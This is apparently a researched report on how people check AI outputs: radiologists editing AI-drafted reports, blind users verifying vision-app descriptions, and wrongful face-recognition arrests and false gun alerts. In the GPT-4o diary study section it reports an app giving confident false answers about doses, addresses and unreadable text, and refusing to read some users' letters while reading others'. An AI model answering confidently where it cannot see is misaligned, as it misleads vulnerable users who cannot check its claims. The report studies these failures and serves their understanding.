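There is less evidence on AI-written reports. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied a model that drafts X-ray reports at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). The model produced a draft within seconds of the X-ray, and the radiologist could edit it instead of dictating a report from scratch.

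The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays reported with drafts and 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they started using the model. The average time fell 15.5 percent, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation.

Other radiologists rated the quality of 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Later corrections were about equally common, with 16 among the earlier reports and 17 among those written with drafts.

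These checks could easily miss a rare but serious problem. If the drafts caused a dangerous error in one report in 200, the 400 draft-assisted reports under review would contain about 2 such errors, while the full set would contain about 60. The reviewers gave unanimous ratings to only 61 percent of reports. The sentence that misled the radiologist may also mislead a reviewer who reads the report before looking closely at the X-ray. Hospitals also correct a report only when somebody notices the mistake.

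The study did not count how many errors the drafts contained or how many the radiologists removed. For chest X-rays, the typical number of word changes the radiologists made equaled 31 percent of the draft's length, but this measure does not distinguish changes of style from corrections such as removing an invented fracture.

In another part of the study, the researchers had the model look for unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention, without sending its alerts to doctors. It flagged 24 of the 33 cases that radiologists had reported. In most of the other 9, the radiologist had called the collapse small or uncertain, while the model's report stated that there was no significant collapse. Because the researchers started from the radiologists' reports, the 33 cases would not include a collapse that both the radiologist and the model had missed.

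Few studies have looked at this kind of oversight. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026. In 66 of them, the AI wrote the report alone and people only judged the result, while in 15, clinicians worked with the AI's text as they drafted. Only 5 of the 101 were prospective or took place in real clinical work, and the reviewers judged none to be at low risk of bias.

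The review collected data on outcomes including errors, omissions, reporting time and editing, but not on the share of the AI's errors that clinicians corrected. Its results suggest that Northwestern's time saving may not apply everywhere. In one study, AI help cut the time to read a brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds, but in another, editing an AI-written summary of the findings took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 for the radiologists' usual method.

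### Letting the AI check the radiologist

A hospital can also have the radiologist finish her report before the AI comments, so that she can't copy the AI's mistakes. *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, a summary published by the European Society of Radiology, describes a test of this arrangement on 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions. The software checked each X-ray against the finished report for discrepancies. Reviewers confirmed a clinically relevant missed finding in 0.1 percent of cases, or about 25 X-rays. Most of the missed findings were lung nodules, collapsed lungs or areas of lung filled with fluid or other material.

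Laurens Topff, who led the study, writes that the software flagged a considerable number of discrepancies and that an external radiologist had to review them. If it had flagged 1,000, for example, only one in 40 would have been a relevant miss. The method can't find anything that both the original radiologist and the AI missed.

Breast screening programmes can also use AI as an independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Eisemann and colleagues report that, in this study, one radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women.

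A later check may still influence the first reading if the radiologist knows about it. The American study acknowledges that its radiologists knew an expert might review cases they did not recall, and that this may have affected whom they recalled. A radiologist who expects someone else to catch her misses might search less carefully, and hiding the AI's answer from her would not prevent that.

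## Interviews and diaries: how blind people check descriptions

A blind person who doubts an AI's claim about a picture can't check it by looking, as a radiologist can. Interviews and diaries show what people do instead, usually at home and often alone. These studies cover real objects, such as tins, letters and thermostats, but people can't report errors they didn't notice. To count those errors, researchers need to see what was in front of the camera.

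### The apps and their uses

With most of the apps, the user photographs something with a phone and hears a description. Apps that use vision-language models, such as Be My AI, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, also answer follow-up questions about the photograph, which older apps did not. Other services connect the user by video to a sighted person, who is a volunteer on Be My Eyes and a trained, paid agent on Aira.

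Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded what people used such an app for. The most common stated purpose was identifying something (21 percent of uses, weighted so that heavy users did not dominate), followed by reading text or numbers (14 percent) and checking a feature such as colour (9 percent). About two thirds of the uses were in homes. One man about to move house used it to find particular boxes, and a Paralympic athlete on a treadmill used it to check that her guide dog was still nearby.

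Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, interviewed 14 users of Be My AI. Five used its row-by-row descriptions to learn the layout of keypads on appliances such as microwaves. It was less helpful with dials, and six people complained about its descriptions of washing machines or thermostats.

### Errors people noticed

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States in September and October 2023. All of them used Microsoft's Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so most of the errors they described came from older software.

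Many of these errors involved page layout. Seeing AI misread the date "10/01" on a work document as October 1 instead of January 10. On a box of brownie mix, it alternated between lines of the recipe and lines of the nutrition table. On forms, it read out the questions but didn't mention the checkboxes or answer blanks.

The apps also did badly with languages and objects that are less common in the United States. One person could not get them to read Korean. Another tried a page of the Quran with Arabic and English side by side, and the app failed to read even the English. A third had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian tradition, which Seeing AI described as an animal. This person could tell the description was wrong because none of their T-shirts had an animal on it. The error with the date was more dangerous, because October 1 is as believable a deadline as January 10.

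### Checking without sight

Blind people can check some descriptions by touch or sound. When an app said a frozen item might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar, one of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed felt the cellophane and recognised a pack of corn on the cob. Another could tell some tins apart by shaking them. A third rejected an app's description of a shirt as "light blue" because the fabric felt like that of the lavender one. These checks depend on already knowing what the item is likely to be and how each possibility feels or sounds. They would not help someone check the dose on a medicine box if the 100 mg and 200 mg boxes feel the same.

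None of the interviewees described using smell, although it could help them check food. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that when a user asks an app whether fruit is ripe, the app should advise them to check its softness and smell.

Memory and background knowledge help too. One person used Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Several had learned the common mistakes in text recognition, such as reading "com" in a web address as "corn", and corrected them without effort. *More Than Just Access* (2026), a later interview study, found that checking was easiest for people who already knew something about the content. One participant caught an error in a measurement that way, without any warning from the system.

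Taking a second photograph or trying a second app takes little effort, but it may leave the user unsure. One person photographed a room, got "clock" from one app and "hat" from the other, and still didn't know what was there. Chen and colleagues' tool for displaying disagreements has the same limit, since it can show users where to be suspicious but not which description is right.

Barcodes are more independent of the AI's description. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) scanned the barcode on a tin, then checked whether the AI also described it as beans. An ordinary barcode identifies the product, so it can reveal a wrong name but not a misread expiry date. Barcodes can also be hard to find. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees spent about six minutes looking for the barcode on a product from a Mexican grocery, and then Seeing AI did not recognise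 it.

Some people test a claim by acting on it. A school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number printed on an office phone, then called the number to see whether the phone would ring. The call went to the school counsellor, so the number was wrong. This was a good check because it did not depend on AI and a wrong number did no harm. Testing a medicine dose by taking it could be dangerous.

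Sighted people can confirm details in passing. The same employee doubted a description of a vending machine in the staff room and asked a colleague, who confirmed there was one. Another interviewee asked the driver who came to pick them up what colour their shirt was. People also learned from a partner or friend where the software tended to fail, so they would know later which answers to doubt.

Blind users can't use heat maps or other visual explanations, and they may not know whether the photograph they gave the AI was blurred or cut off the label. Seeing AI gives some guidance on aiming the camera, but when it announced which edges of a page were visible, people still had to work out which way to move the phone and how far.

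The interviewees disagreed about confidence ratings. One thought they could use a figure such as 80 percent to decide when to find a person to read the document instead. Another objected that the software can't measure its own accuracy because it has no original to compare its reading with. A rating could still be useful if developers had tested it against photographs taken by blind people, but it would only help the user decide when to check.

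Arguing with the model isn't a reliable check either. Be My AI apologised when the school employee told it that the extension number was wrong. When another user questioned its description of a white cane as a hiking pole and suggested "white cane", it kept to "hiking pole". Neither response gave the user any new evidence about the object.

### How many errors people miss

Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, set up a task that let them count the errors people missed. They delivered 15 packaged groceries and a phone to the home of each of 12 blind and low-vision people. Participants heard a list of the products, then picked them up in random order and photographed each one. The researchers' app responded with either a label, such as "diet coke", or "Don't know", in which case the participant tried again. Participants then said whether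 they thought the label was right and how certain they were. They went through all the products twice, for 30 trials each.

The app was right 76 percent of the time. On average, participants caught 49 percent of its errors. They did no better in the second round than in the first, although they decided faster, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8.

Participants' certainty was a poor guide to whether a label was right. They were certain or very certain 90 percent of the time when they accepted a right label and 84 percent of the time when they accepted a wrong one.

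The checks were still useful. The averages imply that participants were right about 86 percent of the time when they accepted a label and about four times in five when they rejected one. Success depended largely on how different the products felt. A participant could easily tell a carton of chicken broth from a tin of diced tomatoes, but regular and diet cola come in cans of the same shape and weight. One person discovered an error only because the app labelled two different cans of flavoured water as apricot.

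This task was easier than daily life in some ways. Participants knew all the possible answers and were looking for errors, and four of the 12 had enough vision to inspect photographs themselves. But it was also harder, because the researchers had deliberately included similar products, and at home people usually know what they have bought. The app was an older kind of image classifier that gave only a name. A vision-language model might have added details that exposed an error or made it more convincing.

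After the task, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify, although the group had missed about half of the errors. People get no signal when they miss an error, so they can easily overestimate how many they catch.

Hong and Kacorri also asked participants how often they checked the apps they normally used. For nine of the 20 pairs of participant and app, the answer was "never". One man said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". This looks like far less checking than Alharbi and colleagues heard about, but some of the difference may come from what people count as checking. One man who said he never validated Seeing AI's output also mentioned that it sometimes got the name of a soup wrong, so he must have been comparing the output with something.

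People may also act less cautiously than they advise. Several of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees recommended using AI where a mistake would do little harm, yet many people in Garg and colleagues' survey relied mainly on AI alone to read medication labels.

### Two weeks with GPT-4o

The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gives the best evidence of how often a vision-language model misleads blind people in ordinary use. The researchers built VisionPal, an app modelled on Seeing AI that ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Twenty blind and low-vision people each used it for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app first gave a one-sentence description of each photograph, and participants could then ask questions about it. Afterwards they rated their satisfaction and trust.

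The app saved the photographs and conversations, so the researchers could compare the answers with the pictures. They collected 551 entries, 375 of which included a conversation, and 626 questions.

The first descriptions were very accurate. The researchers gave a description 3 points if it contained no invented detail, 2 if it contained one and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 92 percent of descriptions scored 3. One of the four that scored 1 described a watch-battery charger as a dial for controlling volume or light.

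The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers judged that 549 of the 626 questions could be answered from the photograph. The table shows the results for those 549.

| Result | All answerable questions | Questions about text and graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Contained something false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
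| App declined to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| App ignored the question or failed | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

These percentages are based on all answerable questions, including those that ended in refusals or failures, which don't matter to a user deciding whether to believe an answer. Of the answers people received, 26 percent contained something false. For text and graphics, the figure was 46 percent.

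The table also leaves out the 77 questions that could not be answered from the photograph. The app should have declined to answer these, but the researchers noticed that it still gave confident answers when text was unreadable.

Many of the false details were small and believable, such as a wrong address, cooking time, number of servings or medicine dose. One participant learned that the app had misread an aeroplane seat number only when the error caused confusion during boarding. Another asked how to change a printer cartridge, and the app falsely claimed that the printer had braille markings. He could check this by touch, and he challenged the claim.

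Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training contributed to the gap between descriptions and answers. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their responses, and people may prefer a plausible answer to an admission of uncertainty. The study did not test this. A simpler explanation is that a one-sentence description can cover only the most obvious things in a picture, while a question about a cooking time requires the model to read small print.

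All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based only on the AI's information. They also knew the app was recording them. Beginners might ask different questions, and people whose photographs stay private might ask about more sensitive things.

### Whether trust outran reliability

Two years before the GPT-4o study, some of the same researchers published *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a similar study of a weaker model. They gave 16 people an app that used Microsoft's image-description software and did not answer questions.

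| | Microsoft software | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 | 20 |
| Entries analysed | 316 | 551 |
| Descriptions with the top accuracy score | 32% | 92% |
| Average satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |
| Average trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |

The two studies rated trust on different scales, both starting at 1. The earlier average is 48 percent of the way from the bottom of its scale to the top, and the later one is 69 percent. On a four-point scale, the later average would be about 3.07. This conversion is rough because the labels also differed. The top rating was "to a great extent" in the first study and "extremely trustworthy" in the second.

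The accuracy scores are even harder to compare. A score of 3 in the earlier study meant that a description mostly matched what a sighted person would perceive, while in the later study it meant that the description contained nothing false, even if it left out what mattered. For example, one man in the earlier study was disappointed that the description of his kitchen sink photo mentioned neither the dishes nor the silverware, but that description could have scored 3 under the later rule.

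GPT-4o was clearly better at describing photographs. Trust rose less than the share of top-scoring descriptions, so by that measure it did not increase more than reliability. But the earlier app could not answer questions, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 22.2 percent error rate.

The later study's own figures give more reason for concern. Participants each received about six answers that contained something false, yet only 26 of their 446 trust ratings were in the bottom two categories. They typically gave low ratings after finding the error by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. These numbers don't show exactly how many errors people believed, because one entry could contain several false answers and a middling rating may reflect some doubt. The paper also doesn't report how trust differed between entries with and without false answers, which would show whether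 people could tell them apart.

One participant gradually stopped cross-checking as the app gave her more answers that seemed accurate. That may have been reasonable for descriptions, which were almost always right. But if she trusted the app equally with labels and letters, she was trusting it where it was least reliable.

Error rates from GPT-4o shouldn't be applied to newer models, which describe everyday pictures better and probably misread fewer labels. If the share of false answers fell from 22 to 5 percent, an average participant would receive one or two false answers in two weeks instead of six. That would be a great improvement, but people would have fewer chances to learn which kinds of question produce errors, and the remaining errors would be no easier to detect. Repeating the diary study with a current model would show whether it still gets doses and addresses wrong.

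### The cost of asking someone

Asking a sighted person is often the best check, and sometimes that person can do the whole task better than the AI. Xie and colleagues interviewed a woman who gave up on an app and called a Be My Eyes volunteer to help her set a thermostat. He told her it seemed to be at 69 degrees, asked what she wanted, and watched as she turned it to 71. A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* called a volunteer when the AI behaved strangely with money or an important document.

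But waiting for a volunteer takes time, and trained agents cost money. People may also not want to depend on others for small things. In Hong and Kacorri's interviews, only three of the 12 participants asked sighted people nearby to review their photographs, and one used remote helpers.

Checking a description can also expose private information. About one in six entries in the GPT-4o diary study contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial details or people's faces. Someone who asks a neighbour to check an AI's reading of a payslip has to show the neighbour the payslip. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees asked their father where to point the camera on a utility bill, so that the photograph would show the amount due but not the account number. This kept the account number from the app, but the father still saw the bill.

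AI companies' privacy rules can make this worse. GPT-4o refused to read personal details on one participant's letter, but transcribed another's in full, including his salary details. It refused to tell one woman about gender or eye color, but described two other participants' appearance to them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that people may have no other easy way to get such information privately. If an app tries to protect privacy by refusing to read a letter, its user may have to show the letter to somebody else.

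These burdens are part of the argument that an imperfect description can be better than none. One participant asked about the buttons above his aeroplane seat and got an inaccurate answer, but it still helped him begin to understand the panel. In the earlier diary study, satisfaction and trust did not always depend on accuracy, because people could combine a partly correct description with what they already knew. For example, someone looking for a particular garment might narrow the choice by touch, then need only a vague description to identify it.

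The argument is weaker when the user cannot tell which part of the description is wrong or what is missing from it. One woman in Gonzalez and colleagues' study wanted to enter a chapel alone. The description did not mention any people, so she concluded that the chapel was empty. She may well have been right, but the software had not described the chapel as empty, and it would not have mentioned anyone outside the frame.

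*Beyond Being Accurate* shows that even correct descriptions can leave such gaps. Sighted researchers played the part of an AI, describing 3D computer models from prepared scripts to 10 blind and low-vision people, who asked questions and then made copies in clay. The descriptions gave participants a general impression of the objects but were not enough for them to specify changes, because that required knowing about features they had not known to ask about. A better image model would not solve this by itself, because the answers were already accurate.

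### Live video

With live video, a user can ask questions while moving the camera instead of taking one photograph at a time. *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025) reports on eight blind or visually impaired people who tried the video mode that OpenAI released in late 2024. They used it to find objects and recognise landmarks in unfamiliar indoor and outdoor places. The video mode gave useful guidance when the scene was still, but it did not provide the running descriptions they needed when things were moving. It also made mistakes about position and distance.

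Participants still used the descriptions to supplement their usual ways of getting around. Someone already using a cane can treat "there is a door ahead" as a suggestion and find the door by touch. A claim that no car is coming is much harder to check, and it may be out of date by the time the user hears it.

AI also gets positions wrong outside video. In the GPT-4o diary study, almost a third of the answers to questions about location contained false information, although there were only 21 such questions. The live video evidence is also limited. Eight people trying one early product is too small a test to establish how often live video misleads its users, and later versions may do better.

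### Judgements of appearance

Some questions have no agreed answer to check a description against. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* summarises a BBC article by Milagros Costabel, a blind journalist who used Be My Eyes' AI as a mirror while applying skin-care products. It told her that her face would be closer to what her culture "objectively" considers beautiful if her jaw were less elongated. A sighted friend could confirm the shape of her jaw, but could only offer another opinion on whether it made her less beautiful.

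Costabel also interviewed a 20-year-old blind man who used AI to choose photographs for a dating profile. The descriptions of his hair colour and expression did not match his own idea of them, and he said such mismatches can make a person feel insecure. He could at least check his hair colour by asking other people. Psychologists quoted in the article worry that judgements of beauty could contribute to anxiety and depression, and that blind people may be especially vulnerable because they can't assess the picture themselves.

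Vision Australia (2026), which serves blind and low-vision people, presents these "AI mirrors" as a way to check one's reflection without relying on others, but warns of possible negative effects that researchers are still studying. Independence matters because asking about one's looks can be awkward, and friends may be too kind to answer frankly.

Several participants in the GPT-4o diary study wanted neutral, factual language by default. One found it manipulative when the app called a scene "warm", because she did not want it to tell her how to feel. Many questions about appearance can be put in factual terms. For instance, participants asked whether a face mask was on properly, which the wearer can partly check by touch. A user can also ask whether a shirt has a stain instead of whether it looks good, and someone else could then confirm the answer.

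## Case records: wrongful arrests and false gun alerts

A police officer who doubts a face match or a guard who doubts a gun alert can look at the pictures again. Lawsuits, police statements and news reports sometimes record whether they did and what happened next. The most detailed records usually come from lawyers for people suing the police, and the police dispute some of the allegations.

### A photograph on a fake ID

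In July 2025, US marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, where police suspected her of bank fraud. She said she had never been to Fargo. According to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026), she could not post $100,000 bail and stayed in jail for more than five months, until the case against her ended on Christmas Eve.

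The mistake began with a search by police in nearby West Fargo, as Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The West Fargo police were investigating a similar case in which suspects had used fake IDs. They ran the ID photographs through their own face recognition software, which returned Lipps as a match, and shared the result with Fargo's detectives, who had asked for it. The detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photographs of the suspects to the state-run system, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

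Even a correct match would not have linked Lipps to the fraud, because the software compared her face with the photograph on a fake ID, and a criminal can put anyone's photograph on a fake ID. To connect her with the crime, somebody needed to compare her with the person in the surveillance photographs or find out where she had been at the time.

Zibolski learned of the mix-up in March 2026, almost three months after Lipps's release, and immediately sent the surveillance photographs to the state system. Other people then came to the department's attention, he said in KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. The West Fargo police, who ran the original search, had never charged anyone over the incident in their own city because they did not have enough evidence. The Fargo police had received the search result second-hand and obtained a warrant.

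WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* reports the Fargo police chief's first position. Within about a week, he admitted errors and apologised for any damage to the community's trust, but he did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He told KFGO he had found no malicious conduct, only "maybe a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". He also said he had not known West Fargo had face recognition. However, *West Fargo Police Department*, a page in the public database Atlas of Surveillance, lists a $1,000 payment by that department to the face recognition company Clearview AI in 2020. Lipps has sued the city and a detective for $10 million, accusing officers of ignoring evidence that she lived in Tennessee. Fargo's lawyers deny all her allegations and have asked the judge to dismiss the case.

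When organisations pass on a face recognition match, they can also leave out that it came from software. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describe the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank withdrawals in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator emailed an image of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. A recipient ran it through face recognition and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county.

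Those two forces could not have known they were looking at a machine's suggestion. Three investigations of the same woman could also look like three separate reasons to suspect her, though all three came from one search. The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the two people looked similar. According to Yu and Wessler, whose organisation represents Williams, the detectives did not try to find out whether she could have been in Maryland.

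### A "93% match" and a photo line-up

The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes another arrest step by step, as alleged by the man arrested. On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away. The table lists the people who, according to the complaint, handled the evidence against him.

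| Person | What they had | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Officer at the restaurant | Security footage on a screen | Photographed the screen with his phone |
| Sergeant in the county sheriff's office | Low-resolution images of a partly shadowed face, and the search results | Reported a "93% match" to Dillon |
| Lead investigator | The footage, Dillon's police photograph and his denial | Told Dillon he was convinced, then arranged a line-up |
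| Restaurant manager | A memory almost ten weeks old and six photographs | Picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure |
| Judge | The investigator's written account | Signed the arrest warrant |

At least three people in this chain agreed that Dillon was the man, but each of them started from the software's result or from a choice it had shaped. The 93 percent score measured how similar the software found the two faces, not the probability that they belonged to the same person. The database held more than 38 million images in 2022, so it could easily have included an innocent look-alike. The complaint says the sergeant apparently did not tell the investigator how many other candidates the search returned or what they scored.

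A line-up can be a useful check when police suspect someone for a reason other than his looks. For example, if a fingerprint leads police to a suspect, they can put his photograph among five "fillers", people known to be innocent who look something like him. If the suspect is also innocent, he is no more likely than the fillers to resemble the culprit, so a witness is about as likely to pick any one of them as to pick him.

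Face recognition removes that protection. The software chooses a suspect because he looks like the culprit, while police choose the fillers because they look like the suspect. If the software has found an innocent look-alike, he will probably resemble the culprit more closely than any filler does, and even a witness with a good memory may pick him. Her choice is not an independent check on the software's match, because she is making the same comparison.

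Some invented numbers show how much a face search can weaken a witness's identification. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60 percent of the time, and picks an innocent one 10 percent of the time if police found him through a mistaken fingerprint match. If police thought there was a 50 percent chance that he was guilty, her choice should raise it to 86 percent. But if the innocent suspect is a look-alike found by a face search, suppose she would pick him 50 percent of the time. Her choice should then raise the chance of guilt only from 50 to 55 percent, even if she sounds sure.

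Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. The manager may have seemed an unusually good witness because she had told police that the man was a regular customer, but she had also said she was busy that night and did not see or hear everything he did.

Her description of a regular customer was also a reason to doubt the match, because Dillon lived so far away. Dillon told the investigator by phone that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A search of the county's licence plate readers, requested by the investigator, found neither of Dillon's vehicles there over three days, though he could have travelled some other way. The complaint says the investigator left all of this out of the warrant application and never compared the scar with the footage. The investigator also did not ask the restaurant for mobile ordering records, which might have identified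 the real customer.

Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. Two of the agencies involved have since placed the responsibility on another agency. In a statement quoted in *Man sues law enforcement* (Hipos and Yu, 2026), the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the database, said that its results "are never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. It blamed the Jacksonville Beach officer for treating a result as grounds for arrest. The complaint quotes the Jacksonville Beach police as saying that it was up to the State Attorney's Office whether to proceed with a warrant.

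### Two opinions of the same pictures

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at home in Southampton, England, in January 2026 when police handcuffed him over a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that software had matched security footage of the burglar to a police photograph of Choudhury. The photograph was from 2021, when police wrongly arrested him after someone attacked him on a night out.

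Thames Valley Police, who investigated the burglary, say people checked this match. They deny the arrest was unlawful and say it was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" of the footage. Choudhury says the burglar looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours.

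Choudhury says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had looked at the footage and his picture. If so, one set of officers accepted the match and another rejected it from much the same evidence. The interviewing officers had Choudhury in front of them, which may have helped. The first officers may also have been looking for similarities because the software had already flagged him, as volunteers do in face-matching experiments. His solicitor, Gould, suggests in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the first officers noticed only that both men looked Asian. The record doesn't show how long those officers looked or what they compared.

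The software also makes more errors for some groups than for others, and reviewers have to catch them. In research for the Home Office, reported by Wilding and Booth, the false positive rate at certain settings was 4.0 percent for Asian faces, 5.5 percent for black faces and 0.04 percent for white faces. Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer added that he saw no need to raise the case as a lesson for the organisation, because the force was already reviewing the technology at a strategic level.

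Officers who compare only two faces can also miss obvious differences elsewhere that take no face-matching skill to notice. Among the American cases that Yu and Wessler list, Michael Oliver had tattoos covering his arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

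### Why the counts differ

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Yu and Wessler's April count was 14, and the count in Dillon's complaint was 15 as of June. The latest addition was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent almost three months in jail after a search by the same sheriff's office that had named Dillon.

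New cases explain only a little of the gap between nine and 14. Based on the dates in the complaint, at least 11 of Yu and Wessler's 14 cases were public by the end of March. The federation was probably using an older list, though it said "at least" nine, which allows for missing cases. Even the two longer lists omit Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

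Wrongful arrests can take years to become public. Police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but the public first heard of the error in January 2025. For Kimberlee Williams, the delay was almost five years. A person may never learn that software identified them, particularly if police do not mention it in the warrant application. Someone who pleads guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail may never appear on a list of known cases.

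In January 2025, a *Washington Post* investigation looked at police records instead of known victims. It covered 23 departments that kept detailed records of their face recognition use. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match, with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but the finding suggests that police make such arrests much more often than the lists of known wrongful arrests would indicate. It provides little evidence about departments that keep no such records.

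An error rate can't be calculated from these sources, because nobody has counted the correct matches or the wrong ones that an officer noticed and discarded. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York City's police made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in the first five years of using it. The records are compatible with 1 percent of those arrests being mistaken, which would be about 29 people, more than either national list contains for all police forces. They are also compatible with none being mistaken, which would make the technology look much safer than the cases suggest.

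News outlets also favour unusual events. They covered a school that went into lockdown over a clarinet, for instance (AI Incident Database, *Report 6753*), but they don't cover guards who recognise a clarinet and cancel the alert.

### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

Gun alerts leave people much less time to check than arrest warrants do. On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school system's Omnilert software, which searches frames from 7,000 cameras for weapons, misidentified his bag of crisps as a gun.

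Two teams reviewed the alert and disagreed. The Baltimore Banner reports that Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, "verified" the gun and within seconds sent the school system the image, a short video and the camera's location. The school system's safety staff then reviewed the alert and cancelled it.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | School system staff review the alert and cancel it |
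| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | Police arrive, having heard of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag in his pocket.

The school system's reviewers had correctly judged the alert false within two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal made her report. She had received the alert too, because the system notifies staff in the building, but according to a school spokesperson she did not know that the security office had cleared it. The officers apparently knew even less. They were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, much as the Maryland detectives were dealing with a suspect whom somebody had "recognized".

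It is hard to judge how bad the first review was, because Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy. A company spokesperson said the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, and that it still looks like one to most people. Allen, who says police showed him the image, said, "It looked like a bag of chips." The school's reviewers may have had better judgement, or the video may have helped them.

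Both Omnilert and the school system said the technology had worked as intended. This is true only in that the software raised an alert and a person corrected it. A correction protects someone only if it reaches everyone who might act on the original alert. The simplest remedy would be to send each cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and to have a principal confirm an alert's status before calling anyone. As part of its response, the school system retrained staff to contact a senior safety official if they have a concern.

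In Charles County, also in Maryland, Omnilert's alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," the district's director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner. He said the district had not had any false positives. Alerting fewer people leaves less room for confusion, but if the security team responds slowly to a real gun, people in the building will have had no warning. Baltimore County's system is also much larger.

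### A clarinet held like a rifle

Seven weeks later, a similar alert in Florida went wrong at an earlier stage. On 9 December 2025, software from the company ZeroEyes mistook a student's clarinet for a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo. ZeroEyes sends such images to its own staff, and Reason's *Brickbat* (2025) reports that human reviewers confirmed the threat and alerted the police. The school went into lockdown.

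The reviewers' mistake was more understandable than it sounds. WKMG News 6 obtained the police report for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025), and it describes a boy in camouflage and a tactical vest holding the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school was having a themed dress-up day, which the image didn't show. A reviewer at company headquarters might not have known that, although any teacher in the corridor would have.

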